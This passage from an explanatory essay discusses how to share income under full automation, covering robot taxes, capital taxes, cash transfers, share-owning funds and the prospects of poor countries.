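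Robots are also hard to define, since ordinary software and self-service tills replace workers too. In 2017 South Korea passed what some called the world's first robot tax, but it only reduced an existing tax break for investment in automation. Removing subsidies that favour machines over workers is easier to defend than a robot tax, because officials don't have to decide which machines replace people. Under full automation, a general tax on capital income would raise more money than a robot tax and distort companies' choices less.

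Taxes and funds raise money, and **cash transfers** are the simplest way to pay it out. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly 10 percent of today's GDP. In an economy ten times as large, the same payments would cost about 1 percent. Generous payments therefore become affordable as automation advances. The early period is likely to be the hardest, when many people have lost income but the economy isn't yet much richer.

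Regular payments would protect people better than a single grant of shares. As the example of the two families shows, equal fortunes don't stay equal for long, and some people would sell or lose their shares. But a parliament can cut a regular payment at any time, while property is usually harder to take away. A fund that gave people shares they couldn't sell and a legal right to the dividends would combine some of the advantages of both.

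Freeman doubted that governments would redistribute enough, because he was writing after the Great Recession, when ageing populations and austerity were straining budgets. Full automation would ease the shortage of money, so redistribution would depend more on whether governments were willing to do it than on whether they could afford it. He may still be right that people are safer owning property than relying on the state's promises.

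None of these policies would do much for people in countries that own little of the world's capital. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance about people without savings to "citizens of high-income democracies". In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown largely by offering cheap labour, which full automation would make worthless. A government in Bangladesh can't easily tax a data centre in Texas, and it has little money to buy shares in one. Its people would need a claim on income earned abroad, but rich countries now give well under 1 percent of their national income in foreign aid.
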